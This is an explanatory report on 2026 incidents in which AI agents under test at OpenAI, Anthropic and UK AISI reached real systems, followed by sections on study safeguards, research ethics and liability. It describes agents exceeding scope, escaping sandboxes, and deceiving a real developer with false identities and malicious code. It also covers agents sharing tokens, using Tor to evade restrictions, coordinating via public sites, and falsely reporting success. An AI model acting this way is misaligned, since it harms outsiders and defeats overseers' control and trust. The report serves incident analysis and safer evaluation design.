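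Anthropic found no single cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5, but it regrets one decision. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks because employees found it more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released model scored 4.1.

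### Faulty set-ups or faulty models?

The two companies' incidents had several causes in common:

| Cause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Broken boundary | Agents exploited unknown flaws in the package repository | None; the agents didn't need to break out |
| Open boundary | The shared repository had its own internet access | A misconfiguration left the internet available |
| Impossible task | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Two targets became unreachable during the run |
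| Missing scope | None; the prompts allowed only the specified vulnerability | No prompt named the permitted systems |
| Late detection | Staff saw messages in May; the company found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Incidents from January onwards came to light in July and August |

There is a strong case that the test set-ups were to blame. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed as intended. Better instructions might also have helped, given how Opus 4.7 responded to a notice about authorisation. When researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. OpenAI found that, during ExploitGym, models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt.

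But faults in the set-up don't explain everything the agents did. The false statement about the internet can account for at most two of Anthropic's four incidents, because neither Opus model argued that the internet was simulated. A missing statement of scope can't explain OpenAI's incident, because the prompts set clear limits and agents wrote that they were exceeding them. The set-up also didn't determine the outcome in the simulated exercise, where the share of runs with severe harm ranged from 12% to 82% across models given the same exercise.

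The state of the boundary determined whether agents could harm outsiders, and the models' dispositions affected what they did once they could. The relative importance of these two factors varied by case. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times but had no working way to do so, which makes it the best example of an operational failure. Mythos 5, which wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", is the clearest example of misalignment at Anthropic.

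Misalignment here mostly means pursuing an assigned task beyond its limits. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals of their own, hid what they were doing or worked with other agents. By contrast, OpenAI's agents coordinated, practised falsifying records and sometimes gave up their own chance of success to help the group. This happened partly because there were so many of them. Only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents ever reached the message board, but once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others could use it.

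Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped using ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the environment where agents run, and required a microVM for every workload there. It now requires a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses a failure in June, when responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue.

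According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The next incident may come with less warning, since OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for exactly this kind of behaviour. The company is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

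Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then introduced a classifier that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person if the agent appears to be escaping or has unexpectedly reached the internet. It also moved its riskiest internal security tests to stronger sandboxes and now tests new models before release on an exercise with no permitted solution.

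Irregular worked with Anthropic on the July review and began its own investigation. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules:

1. Run the test without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
2. Have the model try to escape the sandbox first, under close human supervision.
3. Confirm that the task can be solved.
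4. State the permitted targets and actions in the prompt, and phrase limits as instructions.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if the model leaves the permitted scope.

The wording of the fourth rule matters because "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone misconfigures the network, which gives the agent a reason to doubt what it sees. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies when the network is open. But OpenAI's agents ignored explicit limits, and the reminders to Mythos 5 stopped working within a few turns, so the fourth rule can't replace the fifth.

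The third rule, checking a task before the run, would also miss some problems. It would catch an impossible ExploitGym task if someone can establish that no solution exists. But it would not have prevented Opus 4.6 from accidentally disabling its target, and it could easily have missed the 24-hour limit on the research model's target. The agent therefore needs a working stop command for failures that arise during a run, which researchers can test beforehand along with the network.

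Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. The terms are broader than those METR had at OpenAI. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it.

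## What happened when agents were given real access on purpose?

OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents off the internet, but two other studies gave agents real access on purpose. In February 2026, academic researchers gave agents mailboxes, chat accounts and command lines, then invited colleagues to make them fail. In July, AISI deliberately left the internet connection open, and an agent used it to deceive people who had nothing to do with the test. No agent had to break through a boundary in either study, so the damage depended on what the agents did with their access, what limits their accounts had and how soon somebody noticed.

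### An open connection in a hacking test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models, which AISI carried out to compare two of its cyber ranges. These are simulated networks in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of data. Each agent worked in a virtual machine, and nobody approved each of its actions. AISI gave the agents full internet access so that they could download tools and have the same resources as a capable human attacker. It also had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, because these filters block hacking requests and would have made the models look less able than they were.

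The prompt named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and those they weren't. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* points out that the prompt neither specified how the agents could use the public internet nor forbade them to deceive people. AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that some agents on the new, harder range also had the wrong prompt, the one for the old range. Under that prompt, the intended way in was out of scope, so an agent that took the prompt literally had no permitted solution.

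AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

### A bug fix from a stranger

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 couldn't find a way into the simulated network, so it searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for names from the fictional scenario. One real project had a keyword from the test in its name. Activity around that project led the agent to another developer, whose email address shared a term with network records inside the range. Mythos 5 concluded from these coincidences that both developers were part of the exercise. Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, adds that the agent expected a machine in the range to install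 the project's next release automatically, so getting its own code into that release would give it a way in.

The agent then offered the project a bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. To get the change accepted, it created several false identities and used them to write to the developers. It sent five file transfers, two of which contained malicious code, and AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read its posts.

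Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, saw that the code was malicious and publicly warned the project's maintainer. The agent denied it, rewrote the change and called the malicious part an accidental leftover from testing. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. According to SC Media, Demir told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI agent and had begun to doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in his own sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request.

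While Demir was testing the code, the agent briefly controlled his container. According to Chaos Labs, it looked for login credentials and tried to make its access permanent, but recovered nothing. The last version of the malicious code relied on an address that existed only inside the cyber range, so it would have done nothing elsewhere, but earlier versions could have compromised people who used the project.

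AISI learned of this on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes, found the malicious request, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They also suspended access to the most capable models across the institute. If the agent had been able to create its accounts over an ordinary connection, the alert might have come much later or not at all.

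AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on human vigilance. It also acknowledges some limited effects in contained settings, including Demir's container.

The agent's written reasoning leaves unclear what it believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes a passage in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but kept treating the developers as part of the scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated copies of the test, where Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. Other models, from more than one AI developer, produced similar results.

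The faulty prompt only partly explains why agents exceeded the scope. Gooding reports that both of the most serious Mythos 5 runs had it, and an agent with no permitted solution has more reason to look for a forbidden one. But AISI found that in some runs agents exceeded the scope even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

### Why nine runs in 43 is not a rate

The runs were not independent, because agents in some of them found accounts that agents in others had left behind, so the table is not a reliable measurement. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, and the usual 95% interval would extend from about 11% to 35% if the runs had been independent.

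In one run, Mythos 5 created 145 repositories and four organisations on GitHub. Some of its code ran in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, a GitHub service that checks software for updates and is built to process untrusted code safely. When GitHub suspended the account, the agent appealed, posing as a human. In the same run, it left an access token, which works like a password, in a public place. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account and used a shared repository as a message board.

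Sources differ on whether the agent meant to share the token. iTnews reports that the agent leaked it deliberately to help other agents. Gooding writes that the agent published the token so that its own malicious code could communicate through GitHub, and that the others came across it. AISI's report mentions public offers of collaboration and instructions for reusing accounts. Either way, a public website linked virtual machines that were supposed to be separate.

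The token Mythos 5 left behind also makes it harder to compare the models. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the token and used the account it had inherited. It then registered with six services that handle internet addresses or open routes to a private machine, and solved four CAPTCHAs. This appears to be the only Sol run on AISI's list, so readers can't tell from the list whether Sol would have done anything similar without the token.

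An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose one run out of 43 publishes a credential, 14 other runs find it, and half of those use it. The remaining 28 runs never see it and misbehave at the model's natural rate of 5%. The expected number of runs with misbehaviour is

1 + 14 × 0.5 + 28 × 0.05 = 9.4,

or 22% of all runs. A researcher who assumed independence would report a tendency more than four times the natural rate. The error can also go the other way. If the first agent's message had urged later ones to stay within the rules, the count would have been too low.

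Dependence makes the estimate less precise too. If the outcomes of any two of *n* runs have a correlation of ρ, the runs contain about as much information as

*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 43 runs and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about eight. AISI hasn't estimated such a correlation, and the published accounts don't establish how many of the ten runs were connected.

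Researchers with the full timeline could get a better estimate of the rate than nine divided by 43. They could count only the runs that ended before the first token appeared, or treat all the runs that used one account as a single observation. They should also separate runs with the faulty prompt from those with the correct one. Red Sky Alliance's *Mythos 5* notes that AISI describes its figure as a count rather than a rate.

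### Was open internet access justified?

AISI argues mainly that internet access makes its tests more accurate. It wants to know what a model could contribute to a real attack, and real attackers can use the internet. Without it, a model may fail for lack of a tool or a manual, and the test will then understate the danger. AISI adds that these settings were common practice among evaluators.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) was most surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing. Since the filters were also switched off, Willison was not surprised that the agents attacked real targets. Chaos Labs makes the related criticism that the main boundary was the prompt, which nothing enforced. On this view, the network has to enforce limits because an agent can ignore those stated only in a prompt.

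AISI's argument supports giving agents some internet access, but not unrestricted access. All the legitimate targets were simulated, so nothing an agent did to a real developer could count towards a legitimate solution. AISI says it granted access so that agents could download tools, which they could have done through a package mirror or an allowlist proxy. These restrictions would block some useful sites, because researchers can't foresee every site that a skilled attacker would consult. Researchers could measure how much this hinders agents by running some with a proxy and a few with open access while someone watches, then comparing how far each group gets.

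Open access revealed deception that AISI wasn't looking for. The technical report, which Gooding quotes, describes this as the first time AISI had seen deception of such severity against a real person, unprompted, in the real world. A closed network would have hidden this behaviour, which is a reasonable argument for having had an open connection once. The argument for keeping one is weaker, because Järviniemi and colleagues could reproduce the behaviour in simulations after AISI knew what to look for.

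Other experts thought monitoring mattered more than the network settings. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that in the summer's incidents, OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's had a connection by accident, and AISI's had one on purpose. He says the labs' shared failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but agreed that monitoring designed for the test should have been running from the start.

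Hobbhahn and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagree about what the incident shows about the models. Mitchell argues that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of agents going rogue hides the human decisions behind the incident. Hobbhahn emphasises that agents from several developers keep acting in ways nobody authorised, although the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. The evidence supports parts of both views. People disabled the filters, opened the network and wrote a faulty prompt. But the agents had been asked to attack a named simulated network, and the prompt put people and systems outside it off limits, so nobody had asked them to deceive a stranger on GitHub.

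AISI conceded much of the criticism. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also admitted that its security team had noticed the traffic through general monitoring, after the fact. It announced several changes:

1. Researchers must justify internet access for each test, instead of granting it by default, and cyber ranges will get the fine-grained network controls that AISI's other evaluations already had.
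2. A monitor will watch each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions that are out of scope.
3. Additional checks will confirm that the task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.
4. AISI will audit past evaluations for similar behaviour. By early August, it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews.

The first change took effect fairly quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published the same day, bases the reforms on the principle that the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

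In August, AISI also said it intended to work with METR on an independent review, whose scope the two were still discussing. The two analyses that appeared in October came from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model. The analyses are independent of each other, but both organisations had a stake in the results.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

The failures at AISI came from agents pursuing a difficult task too far. Agents with real access can also cause damage by following instructions from the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) contains many examples, collected in February 2026.

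One study ran six agents on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, an email account, access to a Discord chat server and an unrestricted command line. It could also rewrite the files that contained its own instructions. The person who configured each agent was its owner. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

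The paper describes eleven case studies of failures, along with several attacks that the agents resisted. The researchers didn't try to estimate how often each failure occurs, because one case is enough to prove that a weakness exists. In a revised version, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice. The software isn't meant for several users, and its developers recommend against letting untrusted people contact an agent directly. The study is therefore evidence about what happens when owners ignore that advice, so its scope is narrower than its title suggests.

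**Destroyed data.** A researcher told an agent named Ash, which belonged to someone else, a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash later revealed that the secret existed, and the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it looked for alternatives, proposed resetting the whole email account as a "nuclear" option, and asked for confirmation. The researcher confirmed, and Ash wiped its own mail set-up, which the owner had to reinstall by hand. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

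Asking for confirmation didn't help because Ash asked the person who wanted the deletion. It would have worked if Ash had asked the owner. A researcher planning a similar study can enforce this in software by making destructive commands wait for approval from one particular account.

Researchers tried four times to trap agents in an endless loop. In the first attempt, the agent Ash monitored its files for changes and ended the job when the changes stopped. In the second, the researchers asked Ash to monitor a file that each check would modify. Ash started two background programs with no condition for stopping. When asked, it could explain why ten such jobs would be wasteful, but it left the existing ones running. In the third, an agent named Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin and took about six minutes to correct the mistake.

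The fourth attempt worked best. A researcher asked Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always add a question. They kept going for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and designed a protocol for coordinating agents. A single long transcript from the OpenAI investigation could be many times larger. The loop used few tokens because the messages were short and infrequent. If every turn had included expensive tool calls, the same request could have cost far more, and nothing in the agents' instructions would have ended it.

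Loops also arose from ordinary instructions. An owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. The owner first had the agent devise a way to track its replies, then restricted it to unread messages.

**Exhausted storage.** A researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations, and each began a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher also sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. After roughly ten emails, or about 100 MB, the mail server stopped working, and neither agent had warned its owner. Each virtual machine had 20 GB of storage, but the mail service had a much lower limit.

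**False reports of success.** Agents sometimes reported that they had finished a job when the state of the system contradicted them:

| What Ash reported | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the email with the secret | The email was still on the provider's server |
| The file monitoring was set up | Two programs were running with no end |
| It had erased its record of a researcher's name | The name was still in the history of the current session |

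The third report was partly true. Ash had removed the names from its stored files, but the report left out the conversation that the harness was still sending to the model. Each of these reports would have passed a check of the agent's own messages. The researchers found the errors by looking at the mailbox, the running processes and what the agent could still recall.

The agents did little on their own initiative. OpenClaw can wake an agent at intervals and run scheduled jobs, but these functions often failed early in the study, and even after an upgrade the agents rarely used them without instructions. Most of the damage began with a human request, so to limit it researchers have to control who can give an agent orders. AISI's tests, by contrast, required limits on an agent that nobody was directing.

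### Agents that were supposed to read the web

Agents given permission to read the web can sometimes write to it too. In late August 2026, researchers from the Nightingale Collective searched the internet for traces of unauthorised AI agents. Reuters reported that they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site was largely dormant, and the agents used it as a private message board for roughly two months, according to Fortune (2026).

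*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents that exchanged thousands of messages to collaborate on some kind of web research benchmark. Willison cites the report *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, whose four authors include Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, and Sydney Von Arx, who heads the nonprofit Nightingale.

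Reuters later reported that the agents had used at least ten more sites. The Nightingale researchers thought OpenAI had probably given the agents hard questions and allowed them to search the web for answers but not to post. Some older wikis accept edits through unusual commands, and the agents took advantage of this. METR's proxy has the same weakness in principle, because filtering requests by type works only if every website follows the conventions.

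The edits are an unusual outside record because neither OpenAI nor the agents controlled the site that kept them. Anyone can examine what the agents wrote and when. But the record doesn't include the agents' prompts or the limits on their access, so the explanation that they had permission only to read is an inference. The record also covers only what the Nightingale researchers found. Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that later findings suggested activity before and after the period in the original report.

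An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity in Germany was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face, so it wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident. This reads more like an acknowledgement than a denial, but it isn't technical confirmation that OpenAI's agents made every edit in the collection. When the second story appeared, the company had not publicly explained how or why its agents used the sites.

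Agents can obtain credentials that researchers never gave them. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that the agents had searched the open web for exposed API keys, which let a program use somebody's account. They used these keys to collect data from a crime-statistics site run by the FBI. At least one key had been left on an obscure GitHub page.

### Setting limits for a 14-day study

Before giving agents real accounts, researchers can work out the most they could lose. Suppose they want to run four agents for 14 days, each with access to a language model, a cloud service and email. The prices and limits below are invented, but the method works for any prices and limits.

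Each agent gets its own account with every provider. If one agent publishes its key, as Mythos 5 did, the researchers can cancel that key without interrupting the other agents, and the loss can't exceed one agent's allowance. Separate accounts also make it easier to see which agent did what.

A researcher checks the accounts every morning and can stop an agent within two hours of noticing a problem. In the worst case, an agent goes wrong just after one check, so 26 hours pass before it stops. If it can spend at most *r* dollars an hour and has a total cap of *C* dollars, the largest loss before it stops is

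*L* = min(*C*, *r* × *t*),

where *t* is the number of hours until someone stops it.

If the model provider's rate limit holds each agent to $12 an hour, an agent could spend $312 in 26 hours. A $300 cap for the whole study would stop it only after it had spent the entire budget. A daily cap of $30 would limit the loss to $60, since the 26 hours can fall across two billing days.

For the cloud service, the important limit is how many machines an agent can start. With a quota of two small machines at $0.10 an hour each, 26 hours cost $5.20. If the account allowed 50 machines with graphics processors at $4 an hour each, the bill would reach $5,200 in the same time.

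| Resource | Limit for each agent | Most it can use in 26 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | $12 an hour, $30 a day, $300 in total | $60 |
| Cloud machines | Two at $0.10 an hour each | $5.20 |
| Outgoing email | 20 messages a day, to approved addresses | 40 messages |
| Incoming email | 50 messages a day, 1 MB each | 100 MB |

If all four agents fail at once, the researchers lose at most $260.80 before stopping them. If nobody checks for 14 days, each agent can spend $300 on model calls and $67.20 on machines, for a total of $1,468.80 across all four. The researchers should be able to afford that total, because the morning check may fail. Each agent can receive at most 700 MB of email over the two weeks, so a 1 GB mailbox won't fill up as the one in *Agents of Chaos* did.

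The provider has to enforce spending limits by refusing further requests. A budget alert only sends a message, and spending continues until someone acts on it. If a cap relies on billing data that are three hours old, an agent spending $12 an hour can exceed it by $36. Limits in the harness apply only to calls that pass through it, and an agent that holds the key can use the account without going through the harness.

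Noticing a problem usually takes longer than stopping it. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. At $12 an hour without a cap, those three days would cost $864, and the hour after the alert would cost $12. An automatic alarm that reacts within minutes would save far more than a faster shutdown.

Agents can also harm other people while spending very little. Four agents could send 160 emails in 26 hours for almost nothing, and Mythos 5 needed only five file transfers and a few accounts to put real developers at risk. The mail server should accept only recipients who have agreed to take part, and the network should block agents from creating accounts on outside sites. Spending caps don't apply to keys that an agent finds, either. The gateway can allow logins only to the services in the study, and a program can search the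 gateway's log for keys that the researchers didn't issue.

When the study ends, the researchers should cancel every key and check with each provider that nothing is still running. An agent may have started a program that runs indefinitely, like the two that Ash left behind, or a cloud machine that keeps costing money after the agent has stopped.

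## What do researchers owe to third parties and to the agents?

Spending caps and network rules limit the damage an agent can do, but people who never agreed to take part in a study may still have to deal with an agent's messages or repair what it broke. Medicine and psychology have long had rules for experiments on people, and computing researchers have adapted them. Whether researchers owe anything to the agents themselves is far more disputed.

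### When a study of an agent becomes a study of people

*The Menlo Report* (2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded, applies research ethics to computing. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the founding document of US research ethics: respect for persons, beneficence (weighing harms against benefits) and justice (sharing burdens and benefits fairly). It adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest.

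Respect for persons mostly means informed consent. Researchers explain the project and its risks in plain language. People then decide freely whether to take part, and they can withdraw without penalty. An ethics board, which reviews studies before they begin, can waive consent under four conditions. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, roughly that of everyday life. The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the research must be impractical without the waiver, and the subjects should get further information afterwards where appropriate.

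In 2012, US rules defined a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. Suppose an agent under test writes to a programmer, who replies. The harness stores the reply, so the researchers have data from an interaction that their software carried out. They could argue that they were studying the agent and that the data aren't "about" the programmer, but this argument is weaker once they analyse the reply, for instance to find out whether the programmer believed the agent. AISI's technical report describes what the student who challenged Mythos 5 on GitHub did, under the label "PERSON_C". AISI could hardly have judged how close the attack came to succeeding without considering the student's actions.

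*The Menlo Report* avoids this puzzle by asking whether research has "human-harming potential", whoever its official subjects are. One of its examples, which applies almost unchanged to AI agents, is a researcher who runs live malware on a private machine to see how criminals control it. Despite several layers of protection, the malware might infect other people's computers. Their owners aren't subjects of the study, but the researcher must still weigh the risk to them against the value of the knowledge.

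On this view, a study needs ethics review if the agent could reach outsiders in any way, even if nobody expects it to. Boards often lack the technical knowledge to recognise this risk and may wrongly exempt the study. Researchers should therefore tell the board whom the agent could reach, as well as whom it is supposed to contact.

### The Zurich experiment

In other studies, researchers set out to affect people. In 2025, a team at the University of Zurich revealed that it had secretly used language models to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the team's accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and earned 137 "deltas", which posters award to comments that changed their view. The accounts' invented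 identities included a survivor of sexual assault and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The system tailored some comments to the reader's age, gender and political orientation, which it inferred from their earlier posts. The researchers reviewed every comment, so the system had less freedom than most agents.

The researchers defended the experiment partly on grounds of validity, arguing that people who have consented to a persuasion study don't behave as they would towards a real manipulator (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). They also called their 10 to 15 comments a day negligible in a forum that receives 7,000. A university response in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) described the insights as important and the risks as minimal.

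The forum's moderators objected that its rules ban undisclosed AI, and said they would have refused permission if asked. They also objected to the false identities and the profiling. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, argued that the experiment had harmed the forum itself, because members might no longer trust that they were talking to people. The comments made up only about 0.2% of the daily total, but readers who can't tell which ones came from a machine have some reason to doubt the rest. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, concludes that rules built around individual consent can miss harm to a community.

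Ethics review didn't prevent any of this. The faculty's committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the university as saying that such advice isn't legally binding. The researchers, however, said the committee had approved their approach and had accepted that prior consent was impractical. The project's leader later received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results.

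The US conditions for a waiver don't bind a Swiss university, but they help show where the defence is weak. A later study casts doubt on the claim that consent was impracticable. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants gave informed consent after learning that they might encounter persuasive information. The researchers could therefore hide the persuasion while still telling participants about the study. They also built a system that alerted them to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so they could step in.

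People who have agreed to this may be more guarded than unsuspecting forum users, so the two designs don't test quite the same thing. But the Zurich team needed to show that the difference justified breaking the forum's rules, and it never made that case to the moderators beforehand. It also did a poor job of informing people afterwards. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, ordinary members learned of the experiment from the moderators, after the moderators and researchers had discussed it for more than a month.

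### Duties before and after contact

Researchers can't ask for consent from people an agent contacts unexpectedly, but they can prepare for such contact. The prompt should state whom the agent may contact and what it may not do on the internet, both of which AISI's prompts left out.

Any message to an outsider should also disclose that an AI wrote it and name a person who can answer questions. The researchers' mail server should add this notice, because an agent could leave it out. If the student on GitHub had known that one AI agent ran both accounts arguing with him, he would have had no reason to count the second account as a second opinion.

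*The Menlo Report* recommends preparing a list of parties to notify if something goes wrong. If researchers can't reach everyone affected, they may be able to reach a service provider with the authority to help. AISI contacted GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. To let the recipient act, a notice should give the times, the network addresses and accounts involved, the data the agent took and any passwords that need replacing. Some people need a warning even if no agent entered their systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies other third parties whose publicly exposed credentials the agents used in the attack.

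Researchers should go through a system's owner to clean it up. If they log in to somebody else's server to delete an agent's files, they commit a second intrusion. They also need to copy the evidence before anyone removes it.

Publishing an account of an incident helps others check their own systems, as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic. But the details can expose the affected organisations, so Anthropic initially planned to release only one lightly redacted transcript.

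The moderators argued that publishing the Zurich team's results would encourage more experiments without consent, while the university replied that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Researchers have a much stronger duty to publish an incident report than a paper based on people's unwitting participation. The report gives affected people information they need, while the paper mainly benefits the researchers and perhaps the wider public.

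### How quickly those affected found out

| Case in 2026 | When agents acted | When the operator traced it | When those affected learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | Two organisations by 30 July, after notices on 27 July; the third took longer |
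| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By the September report; Anthropic gives no date |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before publication on 4 August |

Anthropic sent its first notices three days after it found the incidents, with a weekend in between, but at least 88 days after the earliest one occurred. The first two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything, so until Anthropic contacted them they had no reason to replace the credentials an agent had taken. For the January incident, the delay before notice was at least six months.

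AISI was faster mainly because it noticed sooner. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day of the alert and published its account a week later. A notification deadline that starts when researchers discover an incident would miss most of the delay at Anthropic. Starting from the agent's first action would count that delay and give researchers a reason to monitor runs as they happen.

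### Who is legally responsible?

A court can't punish an agent or make it pay damages, so responsibility has to fall on people or organisations. Candidates include the organisation that ran the test, the model's developer and the contractor that built the environment. In an August 2026 briefing for company lawyers, the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes the summer's incidents as cases in which an actor under someone's authority harmed, or tried to harm, outsiders who had no contract with the operator.

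The firm says breach of contract is perhaps the most immediate legal issue when an agent violates a platform's terms, which GitHub confirmed had happened in AISI's case. For the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic, it points to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and to state laws on computer trespass. It also lists misrepresentation to real people and the effects of malicious code on those who install it.

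The hardest question is intent. The US hacking statute generally applies to intentional access without authorisation. Nobody at Anthropic intended to enter an outside company's database, but Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real and carried on. It isn't settled whether a court would treat such reasoning as evidence about the company that ran the model. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that what an agent understood may affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but doesn't by itself settle the question of intent under any legal standard.

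A claim of negligence would depend more on what the operator should have foreseen. Since the disclosures of summer 2026, an evaluator who leaves an internet connection open will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the result. Developers, evaluators and contractors can agree among themselves who pays, but an injured person outside that agreement can usually still sue any of them. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that statement was about engineering and does not settle how a court would divide liability between Anthropic and Irregular.

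Approval from an ethics board doesn't settle the matter either. *The Menlo Report* points out that researchers with a waiver of consent may still be liable under laws that require permission from a system's owner. Even in Zurich, where people controlled every step, it was unclear who was responsible. The data-protection official Blonski told Swissinfo that she didn't know whether the university or individual researchers had conducted the study, so she didn't know whom to investigate.

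### May researchers deceive an agent?

Researchers routinely deceive agents. An invented company or a fake password is useful only if the agent believes it is real, and an agent that suspects a test may behave unusually well. Some experiments on observer effects also depend on a false promise of privacy. Without deception, researchers would have to give up many valid measurements.

The two main objections are that an agent with a false belief may harm real people and that models may learn to distrust what researchers tell them. The statement that Anthropic's models had no internet access is a useful test of both, although Anthropic believed it at the time and so didn't mean to deceive anyone.

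The sentence did little to improve measurement, because a working network rule would have kept the agents offline whether or not the prompt mentioned it. How much the sentence contributed to the harm is less clear. It gave Mythos 5 a convenient premise for its biased reasoning, but probably wasn't enough to cause the attack.

Anthropic's later experiments are a good argument for being honest with agents, because Mythos 5 abandoned its original route only when told plainly that the server was real. Researchers may need to stop an agent this way in an emergency. This works only if the model believes them, and a model that has often received false information about its surroundings has less reason to.

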